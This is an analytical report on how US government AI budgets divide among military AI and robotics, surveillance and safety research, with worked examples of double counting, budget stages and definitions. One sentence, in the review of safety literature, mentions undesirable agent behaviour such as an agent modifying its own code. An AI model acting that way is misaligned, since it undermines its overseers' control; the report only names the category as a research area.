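# How AI spending divides between military robotics, surveillance and safety research, and whether safety research is underfunded

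## The claim, and what has to be settled before it can be tested

Governments spend money on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by funding research and buying AI products for their own agencies. People often claim that military robots and surveillance get a large share of this money while research on making AI safe gets a small share, and that safety research is therefore underfunded.

The comparison dates back at least to Conn (2015), *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, a news item for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Conn wrote that a $15 million grant for a new research centre, and even the $1 billion behind the launch of OpenAI, looked tiny next to the $12 billion to $15 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI weapons. But according to the Reuters report that Conn quoted, the money was for war gaming,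 experiments and demonstrations of new technology, all meant to keep a military edge over China and Russia. Some of that was AI, but readers can't tell from the article how much.

### A factual half and an evaluative half

The claim combines two statements that need different evidence. The factual statement is that military robotics and surveillance take a large share of the AI budget (all the money a government devotes to AI in a year) and safety research takes a small one. Complete accounts would be enough to check this. The evaluative statement is that safety research gets too little. Testing it also requires a standard for "too little", based on how much useful work goes undone for lack of money and how much harm that work would prevent.

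Some recent evidence on the factual half of the claim comes from the United States. In a conference talk, *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump*, Chaudhry (2025) put defence AI spending at 20 or 50 times the rest of the government's AI spending, "depending on how you do the math". In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected 1,743 federal AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 and found that the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of their potential value.

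Prominent researchers also support the claim that safety research is underfunded. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The estimate is a share of papers, so it doesn't directly measure funding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), based on a meeting with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concluded that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work and that both governments and companies need to invest more in safety.

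Lopsided shares of AI spending don't by themselves prove that safety research is underfunded, as two invented examples show. Suppose a country has an AI budget of $10 billion and spends 80% of it on the military and 3% on safety research. The 3% comes to $300 million. If the available researchers could only make good use of $200 million, the factual half of the claim is true there and the evaluative half is false. Now suppose a country has an AI budget of $100 million and spends 5% of it on the military and 40% on safety. The factual half is false, yet the $40 million might be far less than good researchers could use. Companies or foundations may also already pay for work that a government ignores. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* nonetheless infers a shortfall from an 8,000-fold gap between alignment money and the whole military budget.

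### Three uses of money, and where they overlap

Military robotics means uncrewed vehicles, drones and similar machines for armed forces. Many of them contain little AI. Military AI is a separate category that covers AI software, computing and data for armed forces, whether or not the AI controls a machine. Chaudhry's talk has an example of each. Project Maven, which uses machine learning for tasks such as identifying targets, is military AI without a robot, and Ghost Fleet Overlord, a project on autonomous ships, is military robotics.

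Surveillance technology means systems that identify, track or profile people, whether the user is a police force, a border agency, an intelligence service or an army. Safety research, for now, means research on preventing harm from AI systems.

Military robotics and surveillance overlap. A drone that an army flies along a border to look for people crossing belongs to both categories. Budget documents can also mix the two purposes. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* gave "unsecured borders" as one reason for requesting $113.3 billion in extra funds, a sum that covers far more than drones.

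Military and safety spending overlap when a defence agency studies whether its AI is reliable. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a workshop at which Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that defence buyers set stricter safety requirements than commercial ones but lack the tests to check them. Lohn suggested licensing AI systems for particular tasks, as people are licensed, with tests to decide when a system has changed enough to need a new licence. If the Pentagon paid for those tests, military money would be funding safety research. Similarly, when a police force pays a university to check whether its face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people, the work is safety research under a broad definition, but the money may well come from the surveillance budget.

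Overlap between categories leads to double counting. Suppose a government with an AI budget of $100 million reports $50 million for military robotics and $30 million for surveillance, and both figures include the same $20 million of border drones. Adding them gives 80% of the budget, but the true share is 60%. Counting the shared $20 million once avoids the error, as does showing both figures without adding them.

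### The share, and four choices that fix it

The factual half comes down to a fraction:

S = (spending on the use) / (total AI spending)

The numerator and denominator of a spending share have to follow the same counting rules, but published figures mostly don't. SCSP (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, put federal spending on AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office for buying and testing large numbers of drones and autonomous systems. Dividing the DAWG request by the SCSP total gives DAWG a "share" of US AI spending of about 1,800%. Both figures can be right, but the result is meaningless because they count different things.

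Four choices fix the value of S.

Mishra and colleagues list the definition of AI as their opening problem, because it changes every later measure of public and private investment. Denford and colleagues count contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. That rule is clear and repeatable, but it misses an order for self-steering boats if the description uses neither term. Hardware is also hard to classify. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for drone-type systems for 2026 and spends as much as $9 billion on data centres and computing. Depending on the definition, all or only some of that is AI spending.

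The comparison can count research spending alone or include purchases too. Spending on safety is nearly all research, while spending on military robotics is mostly purchases, so including purchases raises the military share and lowers the safety share. For example, a hypothetical $100 million of safety research is about 3% of a $3 billion research budget, but less than 0.2% of the total once $60 billion of purchases is added.

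**The claim could cover government spending alone or include firms.** Denford and colleagues repeat a projection of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026. Even the full DAWG request is only about 2% of that total. Counting firms also adds AI companies' own safety research. It makes military spending harder to identify too, because the boundary between civil and military technology is blurring, as Bego (2026) describes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*.

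Any test of the claim has to specify which budget stage it counts. The contracts that Denford and colleagues studied have a potential value of $91.8 billion, about 13 times the $7.2 billion that agencies had committed. The 98.9% share for defence is based on potential value.

Almost no government publishes a total for the bottom of the fraction, so researchers have to build one from contracts, grants and budget lines.

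### From request to payment

US federal money goes through four stages. The President sends Congress a request. Congress responds with an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit money up to a set amount. The agency then takes on obligations, which the Congressional Budget Office defines as legally binding commitments, such as a signed contract for equipment. Outlays come last, when the agency pays. If an agency doesn't commit its money in time, the money usually lapses. The fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

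Federal funding can be discretionary or mandatory. Congress sets discretionary funding each year in appropriation acts, and almost all defence spending has traditionally been of this kind. Mandatory funding, such as Social Security's, is provided directly by other laws. The Trump administration has asked for part of its defence money as mandatory funding, through a separate budget law under a procedure called reconciliation.

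In an invented case, a coastal agency requests $100 million for patrol drones and $10 million for research on making their software safe. It requests another $200 million for drones in a reconciliation bill, which never passes. Congress appropriates $60 million for the drones and the full $10 million for safety. By the end of the year, the agency has signed drone contracts worth $45 million but paid only $20 million on them, because factories deliver slowly. It has committed all the safety money and paid out $8 million of it.

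| Stage | Drones | Safety research | Drone dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, with mandatory part | $300 million | $10 million | 30 |
| Request, discretionary only | $100 million | $10 million | 10 |
| Appropriation | $60 million | $10 million | 6 |
| Obligation | $45 million | $10 million | 4.5 |
| Outlay | $20 million | $8 million | 2.5 |

A campaigner could quote 30 and an accountant 2.5, and neither would be lying.

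The real DAWG figures vary even more than the invented ones. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary and $350 billion in mandatory defence money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the request assumed a reconciliation law for the second year running. According to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026), none of the spending bills in Congress in August accounted for the reconciliation money, and the $54.6 billion for DAWG was among the biggest losses. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for DAWG. So "the DAWG budget" could mean either of two figures, one more than fifty times the other, and neither measures actual spending.

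In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Money can also move between budget categories. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the discretionary bill, including $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act doesn't itself provide any funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) points out, although headlines often call it "the defence budget".

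### What counts as safety research

Safety research in the narrow sense aims to keep advanced AI systems reliable, aligned with human intentions and under human oversight, and it includes testing them for dangerous abilities. A typical problem is scalable oversight, or supervising a system whose work people can't easily check. The broad sense also includes general work on robustness, fairness, privacy, security and AI standards.

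People disagree about what should count as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, contrast a "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field is mainly about disasters from future systems, with a "Safety Conception", on which it includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They defend the second because, in their view, it explains what the field's projects have in common and lets people judge work on bias or privacy by the harm it prevents. They argue that this definition is wide but doesn't include everything, since work on whether an AI system's power is legitimate, or on justice for people it has already harmed, mostly has other aims. The definition matters for funding because, as they note, a field's boundaries affect its research priorities and become more entrenched when funding bodies adopt them.

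The published literature on AI safety looks broad. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they address. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent modifying its own code. The review probably overstates the field's breadth, because its search terms included "robust", which pulls in robustness papers, and it largely left out the preprints and online forums where much of the narrow work appears. Still, a count of university grants for "AI safety" could easily consist mostly of work that someone worried about losing control of AI would not recognise as safety research.

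Definitions of safety research also differ on whether it includes security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an attacker. That definition excludes research on stopping hackers from manipulating a model, which the broad sense of safety includes.

Counts of safety funding have often used a definition even tighter than the narrow sense. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a 2017 tally, included only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer science research on verification and control, partly because budget data for that work was hard to get. The omission is understandable, but it means the total should be read as a minimum.

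Targets, by contrast, tend to be broad. The one-third that Bengio and colleagues ask for covers reducing bias and building defences against cyberattacks and influence campaigns, as well as oversight and tests for dangerous abilities. Casper and Mindermann include screening of DNA orders but exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Comparing a narrow count of current spending with a broad target produces a shortfall that is partly due to the definitions.

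### The order of work

This report starts with total AI spending, because every share depends on it. It then covers military AI and robotics, followed by surveillance, with border drones and other shared items marked so that they are counted only once. Next it covers safety research, in both the narrow and the broad sense, starting with government funding and then moving to foundations and companies. It then compares only figures for the same year, budget stage and scope. Whether safety research is underfunded comes last, because answering that also requires an estimate of what more money would achieve.

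## Finding the total: what a national AI budget contains

Researchers can estimate a country's AI budget in four ways. They can collect the spending agencies' own reports, search contract records for AI, sort research grants by subject, or add up the sums governments announce. Each method misses some spending, and the gaps differ. The United States publishes enough data to try all four, so most of the examples below are American.

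### Agencies' own reports

The closest figure to an official US total comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal research on computing. Every year it compiles agencies' figures into tables for Congress. The latest edition, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), covers fiscal 2024 to 2026.

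Agencies first assign each dollar of their computing research to one of 12 areas, one of which is AI. Then they estimate how much of the money in the other 11 areas goes towards AI. For instance, a project on hospital databases might be classed as data management even though a third of its budget is spent on machine learning. The AI total is the money in the AI area plus the estimated AI spending in the other 11.

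| Millions of dollars | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly on AI | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI part of other computing research | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |
| Defence part of the total | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| Defence share | 21% | 20% | 23% |

The defence figures combine DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, with the rest of the Defense Department. They exclude the nuclear weapons agency, which is part of the Department of Energy and reported $60 million of AI research for 2024.

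The table's 2026 figures are only what the President requested, so the one-third drop in AI research may not reflect what is actually spent. NITRD notes that actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed the request. Fiscal 2024 is the only year with final figures.

Some of the fractions appear to be fixed rather than calculated project by project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, supplied $980 million of the $1,674 million for 2024. In all three years it counted the same share of its data-management research as AI, 40.3%.

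The totals also change between editions. NITRD previously put fiscal 2024 at about $3.0 billion, some $900 million less than it does now. It described the older series as nondefence spending, and the new total without its defence lines is $3.1 billion. But NITRD also listed several Pentagon offices among the contributors to the older series, so adding defence may explain only part of the increase. SCSP took its figure of roughly $3 billion from the older series, so that figure isn't an independent check.

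NITRD's count covers only research and development, so its biggest gap is purchases. It would exclude, for example, the $4.2 billion procurement request for fiscal 2027 described in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request...*. That request is larger than the AI research total for 2024.

Most military robotics research also falls outside the AI total, because the budget reports robotics as a separate area. For 2024 the Pentagon reported $347 million of research on robots and autonomous systems and counted less than $3 million of it as AI. If the total included all agencies' robotics research, the defence share would rise from 21% to 26%.

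### Searching contract records

Purchases appear in the government's public database of contracts, so a researcher can search the descriptions for AI-related words and add up the amounts in the matching records. Bloomberg Government, a research service on federal business, did this with more than 100 keywords and arrived at $1.8 billion for fiscal 2020.

The newest figures of this kind are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). It covers contracts, research grants and Other Transaction Agreements (OTAs), which are flexible deals that agencies often use for prototypes. For each award, Stanford HAI counts only the money that an agency commits after AI work first appears. If an agency adds a machine-learning task in the sixth year of a computing contract, Stanford HAI excludes the money committed in the first five years.

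The US total for 2013 to 2024 was about $20.4 billion, including $15.9 billion in grants. In 2024 alone, agencies committed $5.05 billion in grants, $690 million in contracts and $120 million in OTAs. The Defense Department accounted for 74% of the contract and OTA money but only 2% of the grant money.

The total depends heavily on the search rules. Stanford HAI's running totals imply about $550 million in contracts and OTAs for 2020, less than a third of Bloomberg Government's figure for fiscal 2020. A long keyword list catches more contracts that are only loosely about AI, and Stanford HAI's rule about when to start counting lowers its total. However, nobody has published a reconciliation of the two figures.

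Stanford HAI also has contract figures for Europe. From 2013 to 2024, public bodies in the United Kingdom awarded $1.6 billion in AI contracts, German ones $505 million and French ones $320 million. These figures cannot be compared with the American ones, because European records often give the maximum that a contract allows, while American records give the money committed. Stanford HAI keeps the two sets apart for this reason. The 2024 figures, $454 million for Britain and $690 million for US contracts, therefore do not mean that Britain buys two-thirds as much AI as the United States. The European figures also leave out grants, and their breakdown by type of buyer has no separate line for defence.

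Denford and colleagues found the highest defence share, at 98.9% of the potential value of their newest batch of contracts. The share was 76% in their first batch and 95% in their second. By number of contracts, the Defense Department's share of the newest batch is much lower, at 76% (1,319 of 1,743).

Potential value is the most a contract could be worth if the agency used every extension option and placed every order allowed. Suppose the Army signs a five-year agreement for up to $500 million of AI software, orders $20 million of it in the first year and has paid $5 million so far. The potential value is $500 million, the obligation is the $20 million ordered and the outlay is the $5 million paid. If the software disappoints, the Army may never order more. Denford and colleagues found that contracts priced order by order account for most of the potential value in their data, which helps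 explain why potential value totals $91.8 billion and obligations only $7.2 billion.

Still, defence's share probably remains large when measured by obligations instead of potential value. All other agencies together had about $1.1 billion in potential value, and an agency doesn't normally commit more than a contract's potential value. Even if they had committed all of it, defence would account for about 85% of the $7.2 billion.

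The study's breakdown by industry is harder to trust. Denford and colleagues attribute 98% of federal AI spending to two industry codes, but the potential values they give for those codes add up to only about $4.4 billion. That is close to the total for their previous batch and far below $91.8 billion.

### Sorting grants by subject

Keyword searches can miscount AI research, since a biologist may use AI without naming it, or mention it but make little use of it. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, instead classifies each grant by its main field.

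One count of US government AI grants started with 235,692 competitive grants that began between January 2017 and May 2023, taken from Dimensions, a commercial research database. Software at Dimensions assigns each grant to a field, and the count included only the 19,459 grants in "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". A hand check of 200 randomly chosen grants found the labels reliable enough for this kind of count.

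Roughly a quarter of the grants from each of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force were for AI. The share was 13% at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science, and 2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Although the NSF devoted a smaller share of its grants to AI than the armed services did, it made the most AI grants of any agency, about 8,800, or 45% of the total. The Navy made about 2,300, or 12%.

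The method misses contracts, research inside government laboratories, and grants in which AI is important but isn't the main subject. Its AI category also includes image processing, some of which may involve little AI. If researchers count grants instead of dollars, a $50,000 grant counts as much as a $5 million one. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that companies received a smaller share of several defence agencies' AI grant money than of the number of AI grants those agencies made.

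### Adding up announcements

Many governments publish neither contracts nor grants in a usable form. Researchers then have to list the country's AI strategies, programmes and funds, work out a yearly amount for each and add them up. This is sometimes the only way to estimate a country's AI spending, but it is the weakest of the four methods.

The main difficulty is that governments announce money they haven't provided. Schoeberl and Dohmen mention $200 billion from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 US law, for research on AI, quantum computing, robotics and other subjects. The AI share can't be determined from that figure, and many science agencies have received less than the act authorised, according to SCSP. The $32 billion a year for AI research that a national commission proposed in 2021 is even less firm. It is a target, chosen to match federal spending on biomedical research. SCSP treats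 it as one, but readers could mistake it for a budget in a list of large AI figures.

Announcements also mix public and private money. Stanford HAI says private firms are increasingly central to building what governments call national AI infrastructure, and cites OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, which has partnerships with several countries. The full cost of such a project, if counted as government spending, would far exceed everything else in a small country's AI budget.

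Even in the United States, SCSP had to rely on budget requests and other sources to track research money over five years. It blames the lack of standard, timely and accurate reports on what Congress authorises and appropriates. When Congress passes spending bills late and funds the government through stopgap laws in the meantime, it is even harder to tell how much a particular programme will get.

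### One year, three defence shares

The US defence share for 2024 depends heavily on the counting method. It is 21% in NITRD's tables and 74% in Stanford HAI's count of contracts and OTAs. Adding grants to Stanford HAI's count lowers the share to 12%.

| Count for 2024 | Defence | Other agencies | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD, research and development | $806 million | $3,106 million | 21% |
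| Stanford HAI, contracts and OTAs | $600 million | $210 million | 74% |
| Stanford HAI, contracts, OTAs and grants | $712 million | $5,148 million | 12% |

The defence amounts are all between $600 million and $810 million. They are similar partly by chance, since the NITRD figure includes work in the military's own laboratories and the contract figure includes purchases unrelated to research. The shares differ almost entirely because the amounts counted for other agencies differ. Civilian agencies support AI mainly through grants to universities and hospitals, and a count of contracts leaves out those grants. The NSF and the Department of Health and Human Services gave 79% of all AI grant money in 2024.

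The difference between the 12% share in one broad count and the 21% share in the other is harder to explain. One reason is that Stanford HAI's percentages imply about $1.9 billion in AI grants from the NSF, while the NSF reported $825 million of AI research to NITRD. Stanford HAI may be counting the full value of grants that are only partly for AI, whereas agencies reporting to NITRD can count only the AI portion.

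The 74% covers purchases of AI from companies, and the 21% covers funding for AI research. Neither shows that the military takes three-quarters of US government AI money, and the 12% doesn't show that the military share is small, because all three counts miss most of the AI inside weapons.

### Money that the totals miss

In December 2020, Congress told the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, to produce an inventory of all AI activities with the budget line and funding of each. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the result in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

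The inventory listed 685 budget accounts that included AI work, but it had no total, because AI isn't a separate line in the defence budget. It left out classified activities as well as operations and maintenance, and officials couldn't estimate how many activities were missing. When GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations, it found no consistent definition of AI or way of tracking it.

Officials told Congress that AI is hard to track because it is usually a capability inside some other system. A new fighter aircraft may contain software that picks out targets, but the budget lists only the aircraft. Counting the whole aircraft would greatly inflate the AI budget. The Pentagon's reporting rules instead leave out the software, so some real AI spending goes uncounted. GAO explains that the rules exempt organisations from reporting information technology inside weapon systems on the grounds that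 it isn't readily identifiable in the budget.

There has been some progress since then. In 2023 the Pentagon issued a memo on common AI terms. After President Biden's executive order on AI that October, the White House budget office asked the Pentagon for a plan to capture its AI investments, and GAO found the reply sufficient to close its recommendation on the inventory. But the Pentagon had supplied only a plan, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. There is still no complete public figure for the Pentagon's AI spending.

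A newer audit, GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), found a wider problem with technology spending. The Pentagon office that oversees research has no power to certify the armed services' budgets and doesn't receive detailed and timely budget information. Officials there estimated that their data cover only 70% to 80% of technology projects under way, according to ExecutiveGov. The Washington Times (2026) reports that AI was among the fields that received more than $1 billion in 2025. NITRD's defence lines for that year total less, at $855 million. So the Pentagon can't yet itemise its AI spending, at least in public, and even its internal data are incomplete.

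Secret budgets contain further AI spending. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, both take part in the NITRD programme, but neither has a line in its tables. Public databases also omit contracts for secret work. Nobody outside government knows how large these sums are. Almost all of this spending is on the military and surveillance, so leaving it out makes that side of the comparison look smaller than it is.

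### Money that the totals count wrongly

Other errors, such as relabelling, tend to make a total too high. When funders want AI, applicants have a reason to mention it, and it is hard to tell from award records whether a project is new AI work or an old project with a new description. The two grant counts above may show this happening. Stanford HAI's totals imply that AI grants grew from about $0.4 billion in 2019 to $3.4 billion in 2022, but Schoeberl and Dohmen found that AI's share of grant money stayed at around 8% from 2017 to 2022. Perhaps many more projects in medicine and biology began to mention AI while Dimensions still filed them under those fields. Some of those projects would really use AI, so relabelling can't explain the whole eightfold rise, but the rise isn't a reliable measure of growth either.

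Multi-year sums are often mistaken for annual ones. The batch that Denford and colleagues label 2026 covers about 30 months, yet IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, which summarises the study, presents the Defense Department's $90.7 billion as a figure for 2026. Anyone who quotes it as the Pentagon's AI budget for that year is counting two and a half years of contracts as one, and their maximum value as money spent.

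The uneven periods also affect the growth rates. The first batch covers more than five years and the second about 20 months. Averaged over each period, obligations come to roughly $50 million a year in the first batch, $400 million in the second and $2.9 billion in the third. Yearly obligations rose about sevenfold from the second batch to the third, less than the nearly elevenfold rise in the raw totals.

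Double counting happens when money passes through more than one organisation. The NSF leads the National AI Research Institutes, which other agencies help to fund. According to NITRD, the institutes received $118.5 million in fiscal 2023, of which $64.4 million came from the NSF and most of the rest from the Department of Agriculture. A researcher who records the institutes as a $118.5 million NSF programme and then adds the partners' own AI budgets will count $54.1 million twice. The same happens when a university passes part of a federal grant to a second university and both report it as income.

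State investment funds can distort a total more than any of these. Suppose a government announces a ten-year, $50 billion AI fund. It promises $10 billion of its own money and hopes private investors will provide the rest. In the first year it pays in $500 million, which the fund uses to buy shares in chip companies. A headline may put the country's AI budget at $50 billion, a hundred times what the government paid that year. Even the $500 million differs from spending on a research grant, because the government owns shares in return and may get its money back. China's government guidance funds are the best-known case, and anyone estimating China's AI spending, including CSET, has to decide how to treat them.

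## Counting military AI and robotics in the United States

The Pentagon has no complete public figure for its AI spending, but it did publish its AI request for fiscal 2027. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists requests of $58.5 billion for AI, another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated machines, and $20.6 billion for defences against drones. ("Department of War" is a secondary name for the Department of Defense, adopted under a September 2025 executive order.)

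The largest part of the AI request, $46.0 billion, is for computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would pay for adding AI to existing equipment and office work, and $2.3 billion would go to two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. Research on AI itself would receive $2.2 billion, under 4% of the total. Some of the request would pay for testing AI tools and autonomous systems, which is safety research in the broad sense, but the department does not say how much.

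About three-quarters of the money requested for AI, drones and drone defences was mandatory funding, which depended on Congress passing a separate reconciliation law.

| Request for fiscal 2027, billions of dollars | Total | Mandatory part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command systems | 58.5 | 46.0 to 48.9 | 9.6 to 12.5 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated machines | 54.0 | 39.2 | 14.8 |
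| Defence against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 | 6.2 |
| Sum | 133.1 | 99.6 to 102.5 | 30.6 to 33.5 |

The AI row has a range because the $58.5 billion may or may not include $2.9 billion of smaller mandatory items.

The sum is 9% of the Pentagon's total request of $1,450 billion. Without mandatory funding, it is about 3% of the $1,100 billion discretionary request. Both shares are rough because the sum might include software that steers drones twice, under both AI and autonomous machines, and might omit AI built into larger weapons.

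The drone figures are easy to count twice because the Pentagon also advertised a $53.6 billion programme called Drone Dominance, which consists of the $39.2 billion and the $14.4 billion in the table. Adding it to the $54.0 billion and the $20.6 billion gives $128.2 billion, but the correct total is $74.6 billion. The department's Overview Book describes the $20.6 billion in two ways. In one place it is the total for drone defences, including the Drone Dominance part. In another, it comes on top of Drone Dominance and also pays for attack drones and large uncrewed aircraft. The briefing slides in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) use the second version and give a total of "over $74B", close to the $74.6 billion from the first.

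### What the mandatory request would buy

Nearly all the mandatory funding requested for AI and drones is in one section, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The section totals $102.5 billion: $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and $0.5 billion for AI projects.

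The infrastructure money is for computers and the buildings to house them. Pentagon organisations now buy separate clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, as they need them. Officials consider this wasteful and want large government-owned data centres, with some extra capacity from contractors. They also want regional computing centres next to the main military commands, in the United States and abroad, and containers of computers that troops can take into the field. The intelligence agencies would share the system, so some of the $46.0 billion could equally count as surveillance money.

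Press reports also give smaller figures for the same project. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan, called "AI Arsenal", for secure data centres and chips for them. Defence Blog reported the $4.2 billion procurement line. Since the Overview Book uses "AI Arsenal" for the full $46.0 billion, the smaller sums are probably parts of it held in different accounts, in which case adding all three would count some money twice and inflate the request to almost $80 billion.

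The $0.5 billion for AI projects would fund automation in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The $2.4 billion for deterrence is impossible to categorize because the details are secret.

### DAWG and its predecessor, Replicator

The Drone Dominance money was meant for DAWG, the Pentagon's office for autonomous warfare. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the office's $54.6 billion request consisted of $53.6 billion in mandatory funding and $1 billion in the regular budget.

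The Pentagon set up DAWG in 2025, and it absorbed Replicator, a Biden administration initiative to acquire thousands of "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough to lose in combat. Replicator was aimed mainly at a possible war in the Pacific. Unreliable hardware and supply shortages delayed its early deliveries, according to *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

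Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder". Its staff test companies' drones and the software that coordinates them, and tell the companies what works. The Army, Navy and Air Force would run many of the resulting programmes, so a large part of the $54.6 billion would pass through DAWG to them. Adding DAWG's budget to the services' drone budgets could therefore count the same money twice.

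The request was for about 242 times the $225.9 million that DAWG received in fiscal 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

Most of the 242-fold increase comes from routing the new money through an office that used to be tiny, rather than from growth in military robotics. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that for fiscal 2026 the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for drone defences. The 2027 figure of $74.6 billion is about 4.5 times that $16.5 billion total, which is still a huge rise for one year.

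### How much of the drone money is AI

The Pentagon divides the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance into five parts.

| Part | Billions of dollars | Share | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.85 | 31% | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
| Defence against drones | 14.40 | 27% | Interceptors and other defences, protecting more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | 13.53 | 25% | Leased depots, thousands of container platforms, commercial transport |
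| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | 8% | Software and controls that let machines work together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | 8% | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

On a strict reading, only the money for collaborative autonomy, 8% of the programme, is for AI. Collaborative autonomy is meant to let one person give a group of drones a goal, such as searching an area, and have the drones divide up the work. Even this 8% includes interfaces and testing that may involve little AI.

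The strict reading probably misses some AI. A drone that finds its own way when an enemy jams its radio link has software on board, and a drone defence system may use machine learning to tell drones from birds. The Pentagon doesn't price that software separately from the machines. Counting all the purchased machines as well as the collaborative software gives $21.35 billion, or 40% of the programme. That is a fair figure for military robotics but far too high for AI, since most of the cost of a cheap drone is likely to be motors, batteries, sensors and explosives. Other items, such as a leased depot full of shipping containers, aren't AI on any reading.

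In their drone request, Pentagon leaders asked for nearly four times as much for buying machines as for collaborative software. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that they have come to see hardware as secondary to the AI software that drives it, but the request does not reflect that view.

Applying the strict reading to the whole $102.5 billion section changes the result. Collaborative autonomy, AI infrastructure, deterrence and the AI projects add up to $53.4 billion, or 52%, most of it for computing infrastructure. The Pentagon wanted $46.0 billion for AI computing and $16.85 billion for the new machines, so people who say that governments spend their AI money on military robots are describing the smaller item.

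The regular budget also contains large drone programmes outside DAWG. The Congressional Research Service lists $2.58 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, and $1.75 billion for the MQ-25, a refuelling drone for aircraft carriers. It also lists $0.77 billion for a group that includes the MQ-9 Reaper, and $0.62 billion for Triton and Global Hawk aircraft. People on the ground fly the Reaper by remote control, so it is military robotics with comparatively little autonomy. Triton and Global Hawk are surveillance aircraft, so their $0.62 billion also belongs under surveillance technology.

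### Purchases with a research label

The whole $54.6 billion for DAWG is in the Pentagon's research and development budget, though much of it is for purchases. Anyone comparing research budgets would naturally count those purchases as research.

When officials presented the request, Hurst told reporters that the roughly $70 billion for drones and drone defences was "all going into existing systems and technologies", according to DefenseScoop. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the military, said the Pentagon can buy items with research money, though it typically doesn't buy a large lot of any one thing. He thinks the research label suits DAWG because drones change within weeks, so the office would buy a small batch, learn from it and buy something different.

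Whitney's explanation is reasonable, and DAWG would do some real development, especially on the collaborative software. Hurst was mainly distinguishing the drone money from support for factories, so the remark doesn't mean that none of it is for new technology. But most of DAWG's budget can't be research in the usual sense. The Pentagon's entire request for science and technology, which covers everything from basic research to advanced technology development in all fields, is $25.7 billion. Even if all of that went to DAWG, $28.9 billion of DAWG's budget would still be for later stages of development or for expenses that aren't research, such as leased depots.

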